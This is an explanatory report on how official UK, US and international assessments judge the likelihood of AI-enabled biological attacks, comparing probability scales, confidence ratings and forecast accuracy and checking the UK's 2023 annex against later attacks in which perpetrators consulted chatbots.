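# Likelihood judgments on AI-enabled biological risk in government and international assessments

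## What are official assessments of AI-enabled biological risk?

Official assessments of AI-enabled biological risk are public documents in which a government, or an expert panel set up by governments, judges whether artificial intelligence makes biological attacks more likely or more harmful. A biological attack here means the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to do harm. Most of the documents also cover many other dangers of AI, and the part about biology may be a few pages or a single paragraph.

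The documents are recent. In October 2023 the UK government published a discussion paper on the most advanced AI models, with *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* as one of its annexes. That month President Biden also signed Executive Order 14110, which directed US federal departments to study the dangers of AI, including biological ones. Days later, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific account of the risks. Several of the later documents resulted from one of these three events.

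### Who writes them, and for whom

Intelligence analysts estimate what hostile people or states want to do and are able to do. They use both secret and open material, and they write for ministers and officials who have to act before all the facts are known. The UK's 2023 annex is close to this kind of assessment. It draws on research, expert opinion, open sources and intelligence assessments. It covers only the period up to 2025, excludes military uses of AI, and includes a yardstick that ties each probability word to a range of percentages. Readers of such a document see the judgments but not the secret evidence, so they cannot fully check them.

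The first US report under the executive order combines an assessment with recommendations, as the order asked. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it for the President. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and it became public on 21 June.

A risk register is a list of things that could go badly wrong for a country. Civil servants choose the risks, describe a bad version of each, and score its likelihood and impact separately, so that planners can compare a flood with a power cut. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of the National Security Risk Assessment and is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public services.

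Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The impact score therefore describes something worse than the typical event. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), a more detailed register for health threats, states that its reasonable worst-case scenarios are not predictions. The national register covers the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for all other risks, because malicious threats can change faster.

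The UK's view of an AI-enabled biological attack is spread across more than one document. UK officials class AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure like climate change. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a companion to the main risk register, covers 26 such risks, and the biosecurity part of the full *Chronic Risks Analysis* has an entry on the expansion of engineering biology. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks stay in the main register, where the officials responsible for each entry must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The science department also keeps a separate register for AI alone, spanning national security, defence, the economy and society, according to a minister's answer of February 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

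Scientific reviews are meant to describe what existing research supports and where it is lacking. National academies, which advise governments, have long written them. The US Department of Defense commissioned one from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine under the same executive order, and it was published in March 2025. Its topics include the design of toxins and other biomolecules and the modification of known pathogens, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*.

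The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the Bletchley summit, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. Shorter updates followed, including the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to comment on the drafts, but the writers had the final say over the text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

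The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. According to the United Nations (2026), its 40 members serve in their personal capacity, independent of any government or company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The founding resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, and its members interpret this as excluding biological misuse in the military domain. The UK's 2023 annex has a similar limit, so readers can learn little from either document about what AI might do for a state's weapons programme. The panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*.

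AI testing institutes are government bodies that test what AI models can do, often before the models are released. Other assessors use their results. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

A policy statement explains what a government is doing and tries to win support for it. If it mentions threats, it usually does so to justify a programme. On 14 July 2026 the UK published its new risk register and a progress report on the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a likelihood band and an impact score. In the foreword to the progress report, the minister wrote that biological risks pose "an existential threat to our way of life". That sentence gives no probability, period or measure of harm, so nobody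 could later check whether it was right. The same caution applies to the foreword of the previous progress report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025).

In a companion annex to the 2023 discussion paper, the UK government described five plausible scenarios for AI in 2030. "Plausible" there means worth planning for and is not an estimate of probability.

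### Advice and design

The assessments discuss two routes by which AI could contribute to a biological attack.

One way AI could increase biological risk is through general-purpose systems, the large language models behind chatbots. These systems answer questions, but a person still has to do the laboratory work, at least until laboratories are much more automated. Much of the information is already on the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI can quickly gather this scattered material, explain it at the user's level and help when a procedure goes wrong.

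The other route is through biological AI tools, which developers train on biological data such as protein or genome sequences. Scientists use them to predict what a molecule will do or to propose a new one. Someone still has to make and test the proposed design, and many designs fail at that point. Researchers also use these tools to develop drugs and vaccines, and developers have released most of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

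Broadly, the worry about advice is that more people could attempt an attack, and the worry about design is that a capable group could produce something worse than nature has. The two routes can also combine, because AI agents, general-purpose systems that carry out tasks with other software, can now operate biological tools for someone who types requests in plain English. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier agents make these tools to use. They also count some large biological models as general-purpose AI, because users can adapt them to many scientific tasks, so different reports can draw the line between general-purpose AI and biological tools in different places.

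### Uplift, and who gets it

"Uplift" is the improvement in a person's performance with AI over some baseline, usually internet search alone. If 20 out of 100 volunteers finish a laboratory task with a search engine, and 30 out of another 100 finish it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. The same result can be reported as a 50% increase, which sounds larger. Both figures apply only to that task, those volunteers and that baseline. The uplift may shrink to nothing if the comparison group also has a good textbook or a patient colleague.

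Such studies normally use harmless proxy tasks, such as growing a low-risk bacterium. Testing people on real weapons work could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and the results might be dangerous to publish. Researchers then have to argue that people's success at the proxy task is evidence of how they would do at the dangerous one.

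The volunteers' level of training matters a great deal. In these reports, a novice lacks specialist training in laboratory biology and an expert has it, though studies set different cutoffs, and a science undergraduate may or may not count as a novice. A chatbot might help a novice a lot with steps that an expert finds trivial and still leave the novice far from the goal. It might save an expert only a few weeks, but on work the expert could have finished anyway. There are far more novices than experts, so even a small chance of success for each novice could add up. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate about which group gains more from AI.

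Much of that debate is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally gain by working in a lab rather than by reading instructions. A trained technician can see that a culture looks wrong before measuring it, and may struggle to explain how. In 2023, the UK government listed tacit knowledge among the barriers that would remain after an attacker had the information. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, since a user can describe a failed step, or show it on video, and get specific advice. It is less clear that this advice amounts to the skill itself, because a user who is told what went wrong may still be unable to do the step correctly.

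Other barriers are physical. An attacker needs equipment and materials, some of them legally controlled, and has to carry out long procedures without a serious mistake. Governments and companies can also add barriers deliberately. For instance, firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests. A chatbot cannot supply regulated materials, but AI might help a person look for ways around an obstacle, so information and material barriers are not completely separate.

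### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Imagine that the health ministry of some country publishes a short paper on a new AI model. It might contain this sentence:

> The model gives correct answers to nine in ten of the questions that technicians ask about failed cell cultures.

That is a capability judgment. It concerns what a system can do, and a laboratory could test it. Further down the page comes a judgment of likelihood, the probability that a stated event happens within a stated period:

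> A group without state backing is unlikely to carry out a biological attack in this country before the end of 2028.

The ministry then turns to severity, the harm that the event would do if it happened:

> An attack of this kind would put several hundred people in hospital and close the centre of one city for a month.

Last comes analytic confidence, which is about how well founded the judgments are:

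> We have low confidence in these judgments, because they rest on one small trial and on reports from a single source.

Capability, likelihood, severity and confidence can each change without the others. A better model increases capability, but the likelihood of an attack may hardly change if no group is interested in one. If the police arrest the only interested group, the likelihood falls but the model's capability stays the same. A new stock of medicines lowers the severity. If a trial ten times larger gives the same result as the small one, the ministry still judges an attack unlikely, but with more confidence.

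Statements about AI capabilities can be mistaken for forecasts of attacks. In 2023, the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". This is a forecast about a capability, though its probability word and date make it look like a forecast of attacks. Similarly, AI companies repeatedly used the phrase "could not rule out" in 2025 to express limited confidence about a capability. Bengio and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because its tests had not settled whether the model had reached the level of CBRN-related ability at which the company had promised them. Concluding from such a statement that an attack is now fairly likely would require several more steps of reasoning.

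"Risk" is the hardest term to interpret in these assessments. In a risk register, it covers both likelihood and impact, but the UK government defined it in 2023 as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts", which doesn't mention probability. When an official writes that AI has increased biological risk, it could mean that attacks have become more likely, that they would do more harm, or only that a model has passed another test, so readers have to check the surrounding text.

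### The main documents, October 2023 to late 2026

For scientific reviews, the period given is mostly the period the evidence covers, because these reviews describe the state of knowledge more than they forecast. A "defined scale" ties words or scores to stated ranges of probability.

| Published | Document | Issuer | Type | Period covered | Defined probability scale? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
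| October 2023 | Safety and security risks of generative AI (Annex B) | UK government | Government assessment using intelligence | To 2025 | Yes |
| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report, interim version | International expert group, UK secretariat | Scientific review | Evidence to publication | No |
| June 2024 (finished in April) | Report to the President on AI and CBRN threats | US Department of Homeland Security | Assessment with recommendations | No fixed end date | No |
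| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | International expert group, UK secretariat | Scientific review | Evidence to publication | No |
| March 2025 | Report on AI in the life sciences | US National Academies | Scientific review | Evidence to publication | No |
| July 2025 | Chronic Risks Analysis | UK government | Register of long-term risks | Medium to long term | Not the national register's bands; separate method |
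| July 2025 | Biological Security Strategy, first implementation report | UK government | Policy statement | June 2023 to June 2025 | No |
| November 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*, Second Key Update | International expert group, UK secretariat | Short scientific review | Developments in 2025 | No |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second full edition | Bengio and colleagues | Scientific review | Evidence to publication; AI capabilities to 2030 | No |
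| July 2026 | Preliminary Report | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific review | Evidence to publication | No |
| July 2026 | National Risk Register 2026 | UK government | Risk register | Two years for malicious acts, five for other risks | Yes |
| July 2026 | Biological Security Strategy, second implementation report | UK government | Policy statement | July 2025 to July 2026 | No |

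## What do the probability words mean?

The idea of tying probability words to percentages, as the UK's 2023 annex does, grew out of a misunderstanding in Washington. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recounts in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had read it as far lower. When Kent asked the rest of the board, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

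Kent and a colleague then tried to assign numbers to the words. Their first chart gave odds for 11 phrases, but they dropped it because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues liked it, others laughed, and Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. Governments have since adopted similar charts, but they don't all use the same one.

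### Three scales

Defence Intelligence (2023), which serves the UK Ministry of Defence, dates its first probability yardstick to the early 2000s. British intelligence analysts now use an updated version, which the UK government printed in the 2023 annex. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2015).

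The third scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out. The scale shows how an international scientific panel can use probability words, though the IPCC does not assess AI.

Each column below runs from the most to the least probable. Entries in the same row do not always cover the same range.

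| UK yardstick, as printed in 2023 | US Directive 203 | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
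| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Remote chance: 0–5% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The IPCC also allows three extra terms: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The three ranges for "likely" overlap only from 66% to 75%. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to a British or American analyst and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. An event with a 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" in the UK, "unlikely" in the US and "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% for NATO and 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

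The IPCC's ranges are also nested, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too, and "unlikely" could mean 30% or 0.01%. On the other two scales, each term covers a separate range, but the UK's "remote chance" still includes probabilities from one in twenty to one in a billion, a difference that matters a great deal for rare catastrophes.

The UK scale has six gaps between its bands, which together take up 30 of the 100 percentage points. A probability of 7%, for example, is above "remote chance" and below "highly unlikely", and 22%, 37%, 52%, 77% and 93% also fall between bands. The gaps are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has to round it up or down to fit a band, and the reader cannot tell which.

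PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a newer version of the yardstick, with an "approximately equal" sign before most of the numbers. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets common standards for British analysts. In this version, "realistic possibility" ends just below 50% and the next band begins at about 55%, so no term is assigned to an exactly even chance.

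The US bands have no gaps between them, but adjacent bands share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The directive offers two sets of terms for the same bands and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them. Analysts who mix them anyway must add a note that the terms mean the same thing.

### Confidence is a separate judgment

British analysts give a confidence rating of High, Moderate or Low alongside the probability word. PHIA bases this rating on the information and its sources, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Analysts also briefly state the main source of remaining doubt and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. As a subject, AI would tend to score badly on changeability even if the sources were excellent. The 2023 annex gives no confidence ratings for its judgments.

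In the US, ODNI requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. To avoid confusion, they must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is possible" may think that the chance of an attack is high. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, and Congress legislated on the issue two years later.

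IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but the guidance leaves authors some freedom in choosing the level. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to assign an event a likelihood only where confidence is high or very high.

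A made-up case shows how a judgment can have high likelihood and low confidence. Suppose that analysts want to know whether members of an extremist group will ask a chatbot about biological weapons before the end of next year. An informant reports that they plan to. The analysts put the chance that the informant is honest at 85%, and in that case they think the event 95% probable. If the informant is lying, they have only the record of similar groups to go on, which suggests 25%. The overall probability is then

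0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.845,

or about 85%. That is "highly likely" on the UK scale and "very likely" on the US one. An American analyst would write two sentences:

> Members of the group will very likely ask a chatbot about biological weapons before the end of next year. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one informant.

If a second source shows that the informant lied, the estimate falls to 25%, which both scales call "unlikely". Another team might also arrive at 85%, but from a hundred well-documented cases, 85 of which turned out this way. One more report would hardly change that team's estimate, so its confidence would be high. A minister who sees only "85%" cannot tell which team produced it, although in the first team's case the sensible next step is to look for a second source.

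Under the IPCC's rules, the first team would report limited evidence and give no likelihood. The US directive, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Evidence about AI-assisted attacks is thin, so a panel that followed the IPCC's rules would seldom publish a probability for one, while an intelligence agency might well do so and mark it as low confidence.

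The IPCC's separation of the two ideas has not worked perfectly. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the framework has not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that its three sets of terms are hard to tell apart.

### Words that fit no scale

Official writing on AI and biology often uses "could", "may", "has the potential to" and "cannot be ruled out". For example, the UK government wrote in the 2023 annex that generative AI "could accelerate" the fall of some barriers to weapons. None of the three scales includes these expressions, and adding them would not be useful, because "could" and "cannot be ruled out" mean only that the probability is above zero.

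Kent treated "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as stand-ins for "possible", a word he wanted to reserve for important things whose odds nobody could estimate. Used sparingly, such a word is a signal to planners to prepare for something. He warned that readers who see too many trivial "possibles" will stop noticing them. He also wanted to ban "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", which suggest odds without giving any.

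He also noticed that "could" has a second meaning. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they are able to, with no suggestion that they are doing it. Sentences about AI are ambiguous in the same way. "AI could help a terrorist make a weapon" may describe what the system can do or hint at what terrorists will do, and the surrounding text often does not make clear which.

Nobody can score a forecast that says only that an event "could" happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A UK "likely", taken at the middle of its 55% to 75% band, scores (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12, if the event happens and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it does not. The score is somewhat uncertain because the forecaster may have meant any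 probability in the band. If the event happens, a forecaster who meant 55% would score 0.20 and one who meant 75% would score 0.06. "Could" has no band to limit the range, so for the same event the forecaster would score 0.90 if the scorer reads the word as 5% and 0.01 if the scorer reads it as 90%.

Researchers can evaluate a vague forecast by asking readers what probability it suggests to them and scoring that number, as Stastny and Lehner did in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). But the score then depends on the readers' guesses as well as the analyst's judgment.

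The UK's own standards discourage this language. PHIA gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of a sentence that implies a judgment without making clear what it is. In its common standards for analysts, PHIA (2025) asks for judgments that evidence could prove false, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. "AI has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities" has no verbal probability, even with the timeframe "to 2025" that the annex added.

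### How readers understand the words

A scale helps only if readers know it. David Budescu and colleagues have tested this with the IPCC's terms since the late 2000s, beginning with *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por). The largest test, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues), used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. It included about 10,000 people, according to FERN's news summary, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

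Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the probability they thought the authors meant. One group could click on a link to the IPCC's table of what the words mean. The other saw the percentages in brackets beside the words. On average, 27% of answers matched the IPCC's meaning in the group with the link, compared with 40% in the group shown the percentages. People with the link opened it only about one time in eight.

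Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which summarises this research, also reports that some readers put the terms in the wrong order. If the tendency towards 50% holds for security assessments, many people will take "remote chance" to mean a higher probability than the analysts intended.

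The IPCC's scale may cause some of the mismatch, because few people would guess that "likely" extends to 100%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. The researchers showed eight sentences from published US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of the probability, and the researchers measured how much that person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, and the reader scores 53%.

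The average overlap was 32% without any numbers and 66% with the percentages in brackets. A link to the table made little difference, as did a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word. "Unlikely" was the worst understood of the four terms, which is a problem for anyone writing about biological attacks.

These were members of the public. A minister's staff may do better, but Kent's board is a reason not to assume so, since its members were professionals who had argued over the text together. Wintle and colleagues also cite research on weather forecasters, who converted phrases to numbers differently in different contexts even though they knew the official numbers for each phrase. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that readers may interpret the same likelihood word differently when they think the consequences are larger.

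### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Agencies rarely record whether their forecasts come true, so outsiders know little about how accurate they are. The main exception is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each unconditional forecast a number from 0 to 10, but the finished reports expressed likelihood only in words.

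The researchers found 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16% of these forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise. Two outside experts checked the outcomes of the rest. They could not reach a clear verdict on about a fifth, mostly because the forecast described the event too vaguely. A few further exclusions left 1,514 forecasts.

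Those forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything. The analysts were also too cautious, because events happened more often than their high probabilities implied and less often than their low ones did. Mandel and Barnes worked out a correction that would move a forecast of 75% up to 90%, and one of 25% down to 10%. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The forecasts still did well when the researchers added back the "coulds" and "mights" they had left out and counted each as 50%, which worsened the average score only to 0.097.

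In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the two researchers could code 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. This time they translated the analysts' probability words into numbers, and again found the forecasts accurate and somewhat underconfident. So probability words can be scored almost as readily as numbers if they belong to a scale.

Friedman (2025) found nearly the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges gave 63,130 probability estimates in surveys of 30 to 40 statements each. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.280, and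 about two-thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% throughout. Two minutes of reading about this overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects, while the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew and had to defend each forecast to a manager. An official assessment should be closer to the Canadian case if its drafters actually have to defend their judgments in a similar way. Other records are mixed. Friedman describes a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

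The 94% figure cannot be assumed to hold for biological risk. Canadian analysts forecast events within about a year, and roughly half of those events happened, so they had many cases of both kinds to learn from. There is almost no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks. An agency that always called them "highly unlikely" could look accurate for decades without anyone learning whether the right probability was 15% or 0.1%.

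### Words or numbers?

PHIA defends using words by arguing that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data and that a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. A former analyst similarly complained in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the US scale requires people to make overly fine distinctions. The analyst had worked on thousands of assessments and said that only a tiny share used the scale. Readers may also see numbers without their caveats. Kent recalled that his office printed a warning in red on a set of largely speculative tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

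Giving a range addresses most of the reasonable worry about false precision. "Likely (55–75%)" is no more precise than "likely" with a scale at the back of the document that defines it. Canadian analysts had nine numerical steps to choose from and used them well, so their record does not suggest that finer distinctions are beyond analysts. Words do not seem to reduce overconfidence either. In Friedman's study, officials who answered in terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" were about as overconfident as those who gave percentages.

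Numbers are especially useful when an event is serious and its probability is moderate. Kent worried about cases where something important has a 30% chance of being true. "Unlikely" is the correct term for that probability on his chart and on all three modern scales. But the word sounds like a reason to stop worrying, whereas few people would ignore a 30% chance of a biological attack if they saw the figure.

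The experiments favour printing both the words and their numerical ranges. In a 2016 proposal to the IPCC, Budescu suggested putting the range beside each term and letting authors narrow it where the data allow, for instance "likely (65–75%)". EFSA found that all the research it reviewed criticised using words alone. The web version of the UK's 2023 annex has the yardstick at the very end, in a figure description, where many readers will miss it.

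A forecast with a percentage still needs a clearly defined event. For a fifth of the Canadian forecasts, the experts could not determine whether the predicted event had happened, even though these forecasts all gave numerical probabilities. "There is a 70% chance that AI will make biological attacks easier by 2028" would have the same problem unless it also specified easier for whom, by how much, and how anyone could tell.

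## What did the UK judge in 2023, and was it right?

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister announced at the Royal Society "the highly unusual step" of publishing the government's own analysis of the risks of AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said the papers included an assessment by the UK's intelligence communities. That assessment is the annex with the probability yardstick, the UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. The six-page annex covers only the main risks and stops at 2025. The reasons it gives are that AI was changing quickly, that nobody agreed how to compare models, and that the technology had too many uses to assess them all.

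The annex does not link its sources to particular judgments, so a reader cannot tell whether a sentence about terrorists came from an informant or a newspaper. It leaves out military uses of AI, so the attackers it covers are terrorists, criminals and people acting alone. The government updated the web version in April 2025 without changing the judgments relevant to biology.

Some accounts of the assessment changed its meaning on the day it was published. Sunak warned that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons" but did not mention the obstacles that the annex describes. *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, an article in the business-risk trade title CIR Magazine, described AI as "likely" to help create faster and larger cyber attacks by 2025. The corresponding passage in the annex has only "can be used", so the article turned a judgment about capability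 into a forecast.

### What the discussion paper added on biology

The annex accompanied *Frontier AI*, a much longer discussion paper by the UK government. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, commented on the paper, which the government said was not official policy. It covers biology under "dual use science", meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends.

The main conclusion was that the effect of existing AI systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", but that models expected in the near future could change this. General-purpose models could already give tailored scientific explanations and had some ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments. If someone connected them to laboratory robots, or to a "cloud lab" that runs experiments for remote customers, the models could direct the experiments themselves. Biological AI tools could already design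 new proteins with single, simple functions. Developers had released many of these tools openly, which made safeguards difficult.

The UK government acknowledged that no study had yet compared people using a chatbot with people using web search, so nobody knew whether chatbots gave any extra help. Experts disagreed about the size of the risk. The only probability word in the passage is "likely", used for the prediction that future models would contain more knowledge and reason better.

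The two documents also treat supply chains differently. The annex describes them as an obstacle to attackers, but in the discussion paper the government warned that AI posed a particular risk where biological and chemical supply chains already had weaknesses. Both can be true, since supply chains can hinder attackers and still have weaknesses, but a reader of the annex alone would see only the more reassuring point.

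### What the annex judged

The annex uses the word "biological" once, in a passage headed "Weapon instruction". The UK government wrote there that generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. It said other barriers would persist, such as getting components and equipment and acquiring tacit knowledge, but that these barriers had been falling and AI "could" speed this up. None of these statements uses a term from the yardstick.

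The government also gave no probability for a biological attack, with or without AI. It applied the yardstick terms that are relevant to biology to broader claims about attackers, supply chains and technology. The best-known claim is that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks.

"Almost certain", the top band of the scale, is also the most used. It appears ten times in six pages, including in three predictions that something unanticipated would happen. "Realistic possibility" appears once, and "remote chance" does not appear.

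Two of the "almost certain" judgments look alike but differ in what they predict. In the body of the annex, AI would continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated actors who want to carry out attacks previously beyond them. In the summary, AI would *enable* them to carry out such attacks. The first could be correct even if no attacks followed, while the second would be correct only if at least one person succeeded in an attack they could not have carried out without AI.

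### When was the deadline?

The annex contains several deadlines. "By 2025" normally means before that year starts, "over the next 18 months" runs from publication to late April 2025, and "to 2025" may include the whole year.

The drafters seem to have treated some of these deadlines as the same. They predicted that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, and gave the deadline as "by 2025" in the summary and "over the next 18 months" in the body. The two agree if the 18 months ran from the middle of 2023 to the start of 2025. But the drafters also expected some risks to be felt "beyond 2025", which suggests a period that runs to the end of that year.

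The choice of deadline determines which attacks count as evidence. The first well-known attack in the US in which the attacker consulted ChatGPT took place on 1 January 2025, just after the strictest deadline. The 18-month deadline would include that attack but none of the later ones described below. The scores here use the latest deadline, 31 December 2025, which makes predictions that something would happen easiest to fulfil and predictions that an obstacle would last hardest.

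### What AI contributed to attacks and plots

The Las Vegas attacker, a decorated US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel and shot himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given publicly available information and warned against illegal acts, according to The Jerusalem Post.

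The questions police described suggest that AI saved this man some searching. But he was hardly the kind of unskilled attacker discussed in the annex, and nothing in the published account indicates he would have failed without a chatbot.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 did far more damage. It destroyed the building, killed the bomber and injured others. Records from an AI chat application show that in January he had researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that another man shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor and later paid for 90 more. The two men also spent time "running experiments" in the bomber's garage, according to the affidavit. The FBI described the bomber's chemicals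 as commercially available, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

AI supplied some technical information in this case, but the public record doesn't show how much of it was used to make the bomb. If the allegations are correct, another person supplied the materials. So the bomber depended on a physical supply chain, as the annex predicted, but needing to obtain materials did not stop him.

Two more explosives cases followed. In July, US authorities accused a Long Island man of building homemade bombs with guidance from AI and taking them to Manhattan, according to Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025). Prosecutors also referred to online guides, so it is hard to tell how much of the guidance came from the chatbot rather than ordinary web pages. In November, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least 11 people. Investigators found that one of the accused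 had searched YouTube and ChatGPT for how to make a rocket, according to The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*. The recorded searches were therefore about a different weapon from the one used in the attack.

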